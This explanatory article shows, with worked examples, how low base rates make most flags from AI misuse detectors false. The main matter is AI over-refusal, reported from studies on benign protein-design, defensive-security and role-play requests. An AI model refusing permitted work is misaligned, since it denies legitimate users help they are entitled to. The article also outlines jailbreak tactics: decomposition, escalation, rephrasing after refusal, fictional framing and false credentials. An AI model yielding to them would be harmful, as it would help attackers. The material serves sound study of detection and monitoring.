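# False positives and base rates when AI misuse detectors flag benign users

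## What a misuse flag means when misuse is rare

Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents monitor how people use them, and they automate much of this work. A misuse detector is a program, often a language model, that reads conversations and flags those that look like attempts at fraud, hacking, weapon-making or something else the provider forbids. Some flags are false positives, meaning the user was doing nothing wrong. The share of flags that are false depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are real misuse. When the base rate is very low, nearly all of a detector's flags can be false even if it seldom errs. Psychologists described this problem in the 1950s, and computer-security researchers encountered it again around 2000. AI providers now face a hard version of it because they look for harmful projects spread over a whole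 conversation, and many honest conversations follow the same course.

In one hypothetical conversation, a student writing a term paper on payment fraud asks a chatbot how mid-sized companies approve invoices, which employees handle a supplier's change of bank details, why those employees trust some emails more than others, and how a genuine year-end payment request usually reads. In another, someone who has picked out a company to steal from asks the same four questions in the same order and in nearly the same words.

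Both conversations show escalation, a sequence of questions that moves from general or harmless matters towards specific or dangerous ones. The second is also a decomposition attack, because the thief has split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless and will combine the answers afterwards. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) formally define such an attack as a harmful intent and a list of sub-requests that together accomplish it, though no single one does. Their test material includes 582 harmful tasks that an earlier project had split in this way into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, so an attack can fit into a conversation of ordinary length. The student's conversation is a look-alike, meaning that it has a legitimate purpose but its questions escalate as an attacker's would.

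A provider can screen single messages or whole conversations. Message-level screening would rightly pass all eight questions, since each is sensible by itself. Decomposition attacks are a main reason for conversation-level flags, because the evidence of the attack lies in how the questions combine. But the student's questions combine in the same way as the thief's, so any pattern in their order or direction that would let a detector catch the thief also appears in the student's conversation. The difference between the two people may never appear in the text.

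### Four outcomes and the rates they define

A detector normally scores each conversation and flags those whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested, for instance, rate suspicion from 1 to 10. Once the threshold is set, every conversation falls into one of four cells.

| | Real misuse | Benign conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises a flag | True positive | False positive |
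| Detector raises no flag | False negative (a miss) | True negative |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all conversations that are misuse. The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or true-positive rate, is the share of misuse conversations that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations that it flags. Medical writers usually give the complement of this rate, specificity, so a specificity of 99% is a false-positive rate of 1%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that are real misuse.

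The detection rate and the false-positive rate each use counts from only one column of the table, so a developer can measure them on test conversations with any mix of misuse and benign use. Precision uses counts from both columns in a row, so it changes when the proportion of misuse changes, even if the detector and its threshold stay the same.

### From the detection rate to precision

Someone who has just received a flag wants to know the precision, that is, how likely the flag is to be right. Laboratory tests yield the two column rates. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for turning a conditional probability round, connects them:

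P(misuse given flag) = P(flag given misuse) × P(misuse) / P(flag)

Flags come from two sources, misuse that the detector catches and benign conversations that it flags by mistake, so P(flag) is the sum of the two. Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, and the theorem becomes

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, 1 − π is close to 1, so the second term of the denominator is close to f and the first is close to 0.

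*Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, an article for clinicians, applies Bayes' theorem to a disease that one person in a thousand has and a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In an imagined sample of 100,000 people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 999 of the 99,900 who are well. A patient with a positive result therefore has about a 9% chance of having the disease. False positives can outnumber true positives at much higher base rates too. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring with language models, gives an example in which 8 of every 100 queries are malicious and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The detector flags about 7 of the 8 malicious queries and about 9 of the 92 benign ones, so its precision is 44%.

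There is a second way to write the theorem that makes the arithmetic easier to do in one's head. State it once for misuse and once for benign use, and divide the first by the second. P(flag) appears in both and cancels, leaving

odds of misuse after a flag = odds of misuse before it × (d / f)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a flag is on a harmful conversation than on a benign one. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* describes medical diagnosis in the same terms, with the doctor combining a prior probability of disease with a test's likelihood ratio. In the *PreAct-Bench* example, the prior odds are 8 to 92 and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying them gives odds of 72 to 92 after a flag, which is again a probability of 44%.

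The odds form also applies to the student and the thief. Suppose that 10,000 students and accountants ask a chatbot about payment fraud for every thief who does, and that a student is as likely as a thief to ask those four questions in that order. The likelihood ratio of the sequence is then 1, so reading the entire transcript leaves the odds that the user is a thief at 1 to 10,000. A more skilled reader could not improve on those odds if the transcript is the only evidence and the two groups really do write alike.

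### Ten million conversations a day

Now suppose a provider has 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is misuse. These figures are made up, and the base rate is not an estimate of how common misuse is. Each day there are 100 harmful conversations and 9,999,900 benign ones. At a detection rate of 90%, the detector catches 90 of the harmful conversations and misses 10.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector also flags about 100,000 benign conversations a day. Only 90 of the 100,089 flagged conversations are misuse, a precision of 0.09%. A false-positive rate a hundred times lower, 0.01%, still produces about 1,000 false flags a day, for a precision of 8.3%. The table extends the calculation in both directions.

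| False-positive rate | False flags a day | False flags for each true one | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,000,000 | 11,111 | 0.009% |
| 1% | about 100,000 | 1,111 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 111 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 11 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 0.0009% | about 90 | 1 | 50% |

For half of the flags to be right, the detector must raise no more than about 9 false flags per million benign conversations. There are roughly 100,000 benign conversations for each harmful one, so the detector must be about 100,000 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a benign one (the likelihood ratio).

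A higher detection rate barely improves precision here. If the detector caught all 100 harmful conversations and its false-positive rate stayed at 1%, precision would rise from 0.09% to 0.10%. The ten extra catches may well be worth having in themselves, but the person reviewing the flags would not notice a difference in how often they are right. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases the likelihood ratio by only a ninth, whereas each tenfold cut in the false-positive rate increases it tenfold.

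### Psychological tests and computer break-ins

Meehl and Rosen (1955) made the same argument in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, about the tests that clinical psychologists used to classify patients and predict how they would fare. A cutting score is what a detector's developer would call a threshold. Meehl and Rosen held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that "base rates are virtually never reported", so nobody could tell whether the great majority of published tests met this standard. They also noticed that psychologists tended to treat the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as if it were the probability of the diagnosis given the sign, which is equivalent to mistaking a detector's detection rate for its precision. *Equating Inverse Probabilities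 in Implicit Personality Judgments* later studied this tendency experimentally.

Their standard is hard for misuse detectors to meet. In the ten-million example, a provider that never flagged anything would judge 99.999% of conversations correctly, compared with 99.0% for one using the detector at a 1% false-positive rate. Compared with never flagging, each true flag adds one correct decision and each false flag removes one, so the detector beats the base rate only when true flags outnumber false ones. This requires a precision above one half, which in this example means fewer than about 9 false flags per million benign conversations. However, the standard treats a missed attack and a needless flag as equally bad, which few people would accept.

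Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought the argument into computer security, where intrusion detection systems search a network's activity for signs of a break-in. The paper starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A positive result then means about a 1% chance of being ill. The test is as accurate as the one in the psychiatry article, but the precision falls from 9% to 1% because the disease is ten times rarer.

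For the computer case, Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who also has other duties. The site logs about a million audit records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects ten records on average, a figure taken from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs. Twenty records in a million is a base rate of 2 in 100,000, twice the rate in the ten-million example.

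If the system detects every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, about 58% are still real. The false alarm rate matters far more. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day and at most 2 real ones. Only about 2% of alarms are then real, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

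That remark depends on how people respond to false alarms, and there was little evidence about this. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and ships suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. The base rate was also an assumption, and Axelsson calls the underlying probabilities subjective. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact numbers, though, because intrusions would have to be vastly more common to change it. At a site where they made up 30% of activity, the intrusions themselves would be a more serious problem than false alarms.

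Axelsson then compared the requirement with published tests of real systems. Detectors that treat anything unusual as suspect had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Across the weaker systems, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would have been correct. A few others came close to the required performance, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, but that evaluation used simulated traffic. Axelsson left open whether such results would hold up in the field. It therefore makes sense to measure false alarms against the expected number of intrusions, because false alarms on a tiny share of benign activity can still far outnumber the intrusions.

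Axelsson also found that the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, whatever the quality of the system, because nearly everything is benign to begin with. In the ten-million example, the detector leaves about 9.9 million conversations unflagged, and 10 of them are misuse. About 99.9999% of unflagged conversations are therefore harmless, but so are 99.999% of all conversations before any detector is applied.

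### How test sets hide the problem

Developers usually test detectors on collections in which misuse is common, because a collection with 1 harmful conversation in 100,000 would need to be very large to contain any. These tests can measure the detection rate well, but summary scores that combine the two columns of the table cause problems. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so, like precision, it depends on the base rate.

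Three hypothetical detectors classify a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign conversations. Detector A, the one above, detects 90% of misuse and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Detector B also detects 90% of misuse, but its false-positive rate is 0.01%. Detector C detects 98% of misuse and has a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Accuracy, balanced test | F1, balanced test | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision in use |
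|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.5% | 0.94 | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| B | 95.0% | 0.95 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| C | 98.0% | 0.98 | 98 | about 200,000 | 0.05% |

A and B look almost the same on the test set, although A would raise a hundred times as many false flags as B. C looks clearly the best but would raise the most false flags. A's precision of 98.9% on the test set is accurate for a setting where half of all conversations are attacks.

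In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an outsider takes over by planting instructions in a web page or email. This threat differs from user misuse, but the arithmetic is the same. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors themselves. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is a fair way to compare detectors but doesn't show how often their flags are correct. When 2% of sessions are attacks, this detector's precision at its chosen threshold is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true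 one.

An attack rate of 2% is 2,000 times the base rate in the ten-million example. The reported figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4 for the detector, so at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about one flag in 25,000 would be correct. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. The precision of a misuse detector is uncertain in the same way when it is unclear how many students and fraud examiners are in its traffic.

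Other kinds of detector also lose precision when positive cases are rare. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether another model is pursuing hidden intentions, and found that their precision was high only because positive cases were common. It collapsed when 5% of cases were positive. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools for catching faulty citations, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0% at a 2% base rate, so about 24 of every 25 flagged entries were false alarms. Some models that detected 89% or more of faulty citations had a precision under 3% because they also flagged too many valid ones.

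*HALLMARK* argues that a ranking of tools made at one base rate holds at any other, because the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate decides which tool has the higher precision, and neither rate depends on prevalence. This is true of rankings by precision, but rankings by F1 or accuracy can change with the base rate, as detector C shows. The argument also assumes that the benign cases in the test resemble those the tool will meet in use.

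Some researchers now report measures that don't depend on the test set's mix of harmful and benign cases. *PreAct-Bench* recalculates precision for a base rate of 8% and counts a monitor as informative only if that figure is at least 70% and the monitor catches at least three quarters of the positive cases. Pramod and colleagues, whose main set of decomposition attacks is half harmful and half benign, avoid F1 because misuse is rare outside benchmarks. They instead report the detection rate at a false-positive rate below 10%. That ceiling is still far too high for a large chatbot service, since it would allow about a million false flags a day in the ten-million example.

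### When a weak flag is good enough

Precision need not be high if little happens to the people flagged. Even detector A cuts 10 million conversations to about 100,000 and keeps 90 of the 100 harmful ones, which raises the chance that a given conversation involves misuse from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. If a flag only starts a second automatic check that the user never notices, a precision of 0.09% may be acceptable.

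Psychologists have had a similar dispute over employment tests. After Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel attacked an article by Martin and Terris on the question, Martin and Terris returned to it in *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*. They grant that high false-positive rates at low base rates count against a valid test in some situations, but argue that this objection is generally out of place in hiring. Hiring differs from monitoring because an employer with more applicants than jobs must reject some of them with or without a test, so a test that does a little better than the alternative is a gain. An AI provider doesn't have to flag a set number of users, so each false flag imposes on someone who would otherwise have been left alone.

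In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes two mistakes in responding to signals from a detection system. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. As a remedy, the article analyses "waiting-time policies", a class of rules for what to do when signals arrive.

Acting on every flag from detector A is worthwhile only if stopping one real case of misuse outweighs the harm of about 1,111 false flags. If the action is to suspend the account, about 100,000 innocent conversations a day would lead to a suspension, perhaps including the student's, and only very grave misuse would justify that. The seemingly milder option of human review would require about 2,100 people reading for eight hours a day for detector A, at ten minutes a flag, compared with 23 for detector B. Detector A's reviewers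 would also find a real case only about once in 1,100 flags. That is far below the rate at which Axelsson expected a security officer to stop paying attention, so they would probably dismiss some of the 90 true flags along with the false ones.

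## How students, novelists, scientists and security professionals come to look like attackers

Misuse detectors are especially likely to flag students, novelists, scientists and security professionals by mistake, because their ordinary work involves asking much the same questions as a person planning harm. A novelist who spends a month asking about poisons for a book may trigger false flags repeatedly, while someone who wants a recipe and a cover letter will rarely trigger one.

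Suppose a criminology student on a ten-week money laundering course asks a chatbot in the first week what laundering is and why criminals do it. In later weeks the student asks about the stages of laundering described in textbooks, the kinds of business that handle a lot of cash, the reports that banks must file, and how the criminals in one famous case avoided those reports for years. The syllabus follows this order because the later topics make little sense without the earlier ones. Someone who wanted to launder money would have to learn the same things in roughly the same order.

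A novelist plotting a murder by a village pharmacist first asks about character and setting. Later questions cover what a pharmacist of the 1930s kept in the locked cupboard, how soon the victim would feel ill (the alibi depends on it), what a country doctor might mistake the symptoms for, and what a coroner would notice. The novelist then asks for the scene in the murderer's voice, finds it vague and asks for more realism. Without the drafts in between, these look like questions about how to poison somebody and get away with it.

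A toxicologist planning experiments on pesticide residues asks which compounds nobody has studied well, which cells to test them on, what range of doses would show an effect, and why two runs of the same test gave different results. A virologist's questions also become more specific, moving from a family of viruses to one protein and then to a fault in a protocol. Both need answers they can use in the lab, so they ask for practical detail that the student and the novelist don't need.

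Penetration testers have the most in common with attackers, because a client authorizes and pays them to try to break into its systems and show how it can be done. A tester asks how to list the client's public-facing machines, how to tell which of them run outdated software, whether a known weakness would let an intruder in, and how far the intruder could get from there. A real intruder goes through the same stages. The tester's conversation may look different only at the end, when the tester asks for help writing a report on what to repair.

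### Topic, capability and purpose

A request has a topic, a requested capability (what a good answer would let the user do), and a purpose (what the user wants the answer for). A detector can identify the topic from the text and can usually estimate the capability, but it has to infer the purpose or rely on the user's statement of it.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives four requests on nearly the same topic, each seeking more capability than the last. None mentions a purpose. In the first, a user asks a model to scan a private codebase for syntax errors, which is no use to an attacker. In the second, the user asks for a scan for common security weaknesses, which could help an attacker a little. In the third, the user also wants an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a weakness, for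 anything the model finds. In the fourth, the user asks the model to look for vulnerable systems on the internet and run the exploit against them, which is most of an attack.

The same work shows how easily a stated purpose can mislead a model. Linder and colleagues wrote two requests for identical actions: search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, download them and erase the logs. Only the preamble differed, and one version made the malicious aim explicit. Three leading models refused that version and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues therefore want refusal decisions to rest on technical content. They would have a provider assess five properties, including how often legitimate users make such a request, so that the base rate informs the judgement of a single message. Defenders seldom need to collect password files and wipe the logs, so that request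 is suspicious even without a preamble. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings come from expert judgement.

In at least some cases, whether a model refuses already depends more on the capability a request would provide than on its topic. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that rewriting 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic removed the refusal in 263 cases. Drawing this distinction would avoid flagging many students, who mostly want explanations. It would help less against a decomposition attack, whose parts may all be requests for explanations. Linder and colleagues accept that their framework, which rates one request at a time, needs other controls to catch such attacks.

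### What the usual signals are worth

A detector that reads whole conversations might look for six signals. The table gives an ordinary reason why each benign group would show them.

| Signal | Student | Novelist | Scientist | Penetration tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing specificity | The syllabus moves from principles to cases | The outline is general but scenes need detail | A broad question narrows to one experiment | A survey of the network narrows to one weakness |
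| One persistent topic | The course lasts a term | The book has one plot | A project can take years | The contract covers one client |
| Rephrasing after a refusal | Thinks the question was unclear | Still has to write the scene | Cannot go on without the step | Has a deadline |
| Role-play framing | Prepares for a mock trial or debate | Writes in characters' voices | Rehearses for a sceptical review panel | Plays the attacker for a living |
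| Claimed credentials | Mentions a thesis | Mentions a publisher | Names a laboratory | Cites the contract |
| Work spread over sessions | Has a class each week | Drafts for months | Waits for results | Tests for several weeks |

Attackers ask increasingly specific questions because general answers do little damage, and because harmless early questions make later ones look natural. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Crescendo, which opens with benign questions and escalates by referring back to the model's own answers. The paper notes that such strategies closely mimic benign queries. Jordan cites attacks of this general kind with average success rates of 84% to 94%.

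The last questions in a sequence may distinguish some of these people from attackers. The criminology student can stop at an explanation good enough for an exam, and the novelist at a scene that convinces readers, whereas an attacker needs something that works against a particular company or person. But the toxicologist also needs something that works, and the tester needs it to work against a named target. A detector that waits to see where the questions lead will also have let most of the questions through.

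It is uncertain how many benign conversations have this shape. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) states that natural safe conversations rarely resemble jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards. Its test set of 14,038 conversations therefore includes synthetic benign ones that share the length, topic shifts and growing complexity of attacks. *TRACE* (2026) uses similar conversations for training, each built by taking a single harmless prompt that sounds sensitive and generating up to three earlier turns that escalate towards it.

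Even if look-alikes are rare, they can outnumber real attacks. If one benign conversation in a thousand resembled an attack, the imaginary provider with 10 million conversations a day would have about 10,000 look-alikes and 100 real cases.

Staying on one topic is a poor signal by itself, since nearly everyone with a project does it. Attackers also repeat a question in the hope of a fuller answer, and Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested a detector for this in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their behavioural check is triggered when a sender posts more than eight messages in ten seconds, when a message is far longer than the sender's earlier ones, or when a message shares a four-word phrase containing at least two substantial words with at least two earlier messages. The check does not take meaning into account, so a traveller who asks about "flights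 from Boston to" three different cities would trigger it.

Gosmar and Dahl ran the check on 100 synthetic conversations of 7 to 12 turns, half of them adversarial. It caught 40 of the 50 adversarial conversations, including every case of repeated probing, message bursts and gradual escalation, but missed the 10 in which the attacker switched between senders. Of the 50 benign conversations, it flagged all 25 that contained legitimate repeated questions and none of the other 25, which were long legitimate conversations. With a set of fixed text patterns added, it caught all 50 attacks but still produced the same 25 false positives.

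The 50% false-positive rate depends on the test's design, because Gosmar and Dahl put repeated questions into half of the benign conversations. In traffic where 2% of benign users repeat themselves, the check might flag about 2% of benign users. The more general result is that it flagged every benign user who repeated questions, whatever their reasons. In the test, a flag was only 1.6 times as likely on an attack as on a benign conversation. Gosmar and Dahl recommend using the check as one input to a language model or a supervising program. They did not run their language-model inspector on these conversations, so it is unclear whether reading the content would have cleared the 25 benign users who were flagged.

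Rephrasing a request after a refusal takes an attacker almost no effort and sometimes works. Jordan found that some models grant a smaller request more readily just after refusing a larger one, although others become less willing. Honest users also rephrase, because the refusal looks like a misunderstanding. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated such users in 5,970 conversations with 14 models, starting from 398 requests that look harmful but have a benign explanation. In one, a person taking a course in social media marketing asks how to impersonate a celebrity online. A language model then wrote the user's later messages from a script in which the user might explain the purpose, push back, or reword the request without adding anything.

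Zheng and colleagues scored the answers against a checklist of the harmless information the user wanted. The first answer supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of it, depending on the model. Conversations ended with 37.0% to 75.2% when the user clarified the benign aim at least once, and with 15.3% to 49.6% when the user never did. Turns that explained the purpose scored 16.4 points above a model's average, and turns that only contested or reworded the request scored 7.1 points below it. A frustrated honest user who keeps insisting may therefore get less help than one who calmly gives a reason.

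Attackers can also easily invent a reason for a request. In conversations with simulated users who all had innocent aims, the share with at least one harmful answer rose from 7.9% at the first turn to 12.2% after clarification for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of this rise comes from counting the worst answer in a longer conversation. An attacker who typed the same words would have received the same answers. A detector could check whether a rewording asks for less capability or only gives a better reason for the same request. That would help a student who settles for an explanation, but not a toxicologist who still needs the protocol.

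Attackers can use role-play to disguise harmful requests. Xin and colleagues list an attack, DeepInception, that hides a request inside several layers of fictional scenario. Novelists also put their requests in fictional scenarios, because writing fiction is their job. The amount of detail requested might distinguish the two, since a scene in which a pharmacist makes poison can be believable without a usable recipe. A request for exact quantities goes beyond what most stories require, though some novelists care about accuracy for its own sake.

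Some models have refused role-play requests even when the harm described was possible only in fiction. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) included 35 harmless role-play prompts in its test of four open models. One prompt asks a mage how to assassinate someone with dream magic. DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the 35 and Llama 3.3 refused 8.6%, but DeepSeek-Coder refused 37.1% and Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, refused 48.6%. The two models with high rates are specialized and all four are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

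Yuan and colleagues also wrote 30 longer scenarios, such as games, magical worlds and an ethics course, each with 20 prompts that are safe in context. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of the time on average, while DeepSeek-R1 complied more than 60% of the time. The task was made harder because the models received the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, they received only the new prompt and at most their four latest answers. A monitor that reads only the last few turns of a novelist's conversation has the same problem, because the message that established the fiction may be much earlier.

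Credentials are also hard to interpret, because attackers claim them and honest professionals mention them for the same reason, that models may be more helpful to professionals. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all told a user claiming to be their developer that they could not verify this from the conversation alone. The absence of a claim also means little. The instructions for generating harmless test questions in *SSP-Bench* (2026) rule out phrases such as "for my thesis", on the assumption that real users are direct and expect good faith.

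Legitimate users who say they are authorized are sometimes denied help more often than those who don't. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate single-message requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused, deflected or gave only generic advice in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 21.8% when the student stated authorization, for instance "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% otherwise. These rates imply that about 6% of the requests contained such a statement, which fits the assumption in *SSP-Bench*.

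Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when they wanted something risky, which would explain part of the gap. Campbell and colleagues therefore reworded the refused requests without the statement, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a refused request may succeed on a second attempt even without rewording. The refusal rate was 50.0% for requests that combined a statement of authorization with words such as "exploit" or "payload", but the published percentages imply only about ten such requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks. Simulated users in a study by Zheng and colleagues did better when they explained themselves, but they were talking to mostly newer models and stated a harmless purpose, whereas the competition students claimed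 to have permission.

Finally, an attacker may spread a project over several sessions so that no single session looks complete. Honest projects also spread over sessions, but not to hide anything. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of how creative writers respond when AI refuses them, had writers try requests from the planning, drafting and reviewing stages of their work, which can be months apart for a novel. Linking the sessions may reveal chapters, laboratory results or a draft client report that help distinguish the honest user, although an attacker who knew this could paste in a chapter as well.

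### Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity work

Penetration testers are the hardest benign users to distinguish from attackers, because the two groups have similar capabilities. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it handles cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. It trains classifiers, which are separate AI systems that work alongside the model, to sort requests into four categories.

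| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving through a network after a break-in | Block until Anthropic has better controls on who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
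| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, malware reverse engineering, education | Allow |

Dual-use work can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that it would rather allow but blocks out of caution. The margin includes all blocked requests in the low-risk category and some benign ones, and Anthropic expects any block in the benign category to be a false positive. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A student preparing for a security certificate is in the benign category, and a novelist who wants a high-level description of a hack probably is too. The student of payment fraud is outside the scheme because these classifiers do not cover fraud without malware or another cyber element.

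Penetration testing is listed by name in the high-risk category. Anthropic acknowledges that the activities in this category are part of security professionals' daily work, and says that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". This is hard to dispute for a penetration test, since the same commands sent to the same server are a crime unless the owner ordered them. But a contract covers only certain systems for a certain time, so a genuine tester who goes beyond it is doing unauthorized work, and knowing who the tester is would not reveal this.

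A classifier that reads only the conversation has no evidence of a user's identity or authorization beyond what the user claims. Anthropic therefore blocks both security testers and intruders until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. This is compatible with Linder and colleagues' advice to judge requests by content, because the content shows how much harm a request could do, but only evidence from outside the conversation can show whether the user is authorized to make it.

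Anthropic applies different tests to different categories. It blocks some techniques for everyone, such as evading security software, because they help attackers far more than defenders, even though defenders regularly use them. For vulnerability research, it aims to block the discovery of weaknesses that other widely available models could not find.

Authorization is also a poorer guide for the other three groups. A virologist usually has an employer who can confirm that an experiment exists. A student can prove enrolment on a course, but not why they are asking. Nobody authorizes a novel, and there is no accepted proof of being a novelist. *Beyond Compliance* counted anyone who identified as a creative writer, because no standard was available.

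### Refusals of legitimate biology and security work

Over-refusal benchmarks send models harmless requests and count how many they refuse. They measure the false-positive rate of the model's own judgement, usually on single messages, so their results are not false-positive rates for conversation-level flags. They still show which kinds of legitimate work get mistaken for misuse. Jordan sent prompts from ten public collections to six recent models and found that the older general-purpose collections are close to saturated, with few harmless prompts still refused. Models have wrongly refused specialist requests more often.

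Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests for *RefusalBench*. Each set repeats the same task with three different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and either a toxin or a protein from a germ in the most tightly controlled classes. In May 2026 they put each of the 141 requests to 19 models five times, and added 15 overtly harmful requests that any careful model should refuse. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models.

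| Model | Human protein | Dangerous germ | Toxin or controlled germ | Overtly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the human-protein requests. Some of them refused hardly anything, so their low rates don't show that they can tell benign requests from harmful ones. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, also answered nearly all of the overtly harmful requests. Grok 4.20 had almost as low a rate on human proteins but refused every overtly harmful request. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, refusals on human proteins rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, while refusals on the most sensitive targets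 were already at 100%. All these models have since had successors.

The four Claude models in the test also refused design requests far more often than prediction requests, even when the target was harmless. On human proteins, they refused 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, though only three of the 47 sets covered this task.

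Weidener and colleagues score a model by subtracting its refusal rate on requests about human proteins from its refusal rate on requests about toxins and controlled germs. This treats refusals of toxin and germ requests as correct. But those requests also have a legitimate research context, and a toxicologist might send any of them for work. All 141 requests could be benign in purpose, yet a model with the best possible score would refuse every one the toxicologist sent about a toxin or controlled germ.

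In Campbell and colleagues' competition data, refusals also varied with the task. The three models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an incident, but none about reading logs. Anthropic now lists most of this work as benign. Campbell and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole request reached an AUROC of 0.827, while one that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization reached 0.572, where 0.5 is chance. The refusals evidently depended on more than forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues think the refused requests were close in meaning to harmful ones, which is difficult to avoid when a defender's job is to understand an attack.

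## Defining misuse and estimating how often it happens

The base rate of 1 in 100,000 in the ten-million example is made up. To replace it with an estimate, a provider must first decide what counts as misuse. In practice, the term has at least three meanings. It can mean stated harmful intent, where the user makes clear that they want to hurt or rob someone. It can mean any breach of the provider's rules. Or it can mean material help towards harm, where the model's answers make a harmful act easier, whatever the user intended. Four imaginary users show how much these definitions differ.

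| | States a harmful aim | Breaks the provider's rules | Gets material help towards harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief asks four innocent-looking questions about invoices | No | Yes | Yes |
| An angry user wants to poison a neighbour, and the model refuses to help | Yes | Yes | No |
| A scientist in a country the provider doesn't serve gets help with a routine experiment | No | Yes | No |
| A beginner playing with a coding agent produces a working exploit by accident | No | Perhaps not | Yes |

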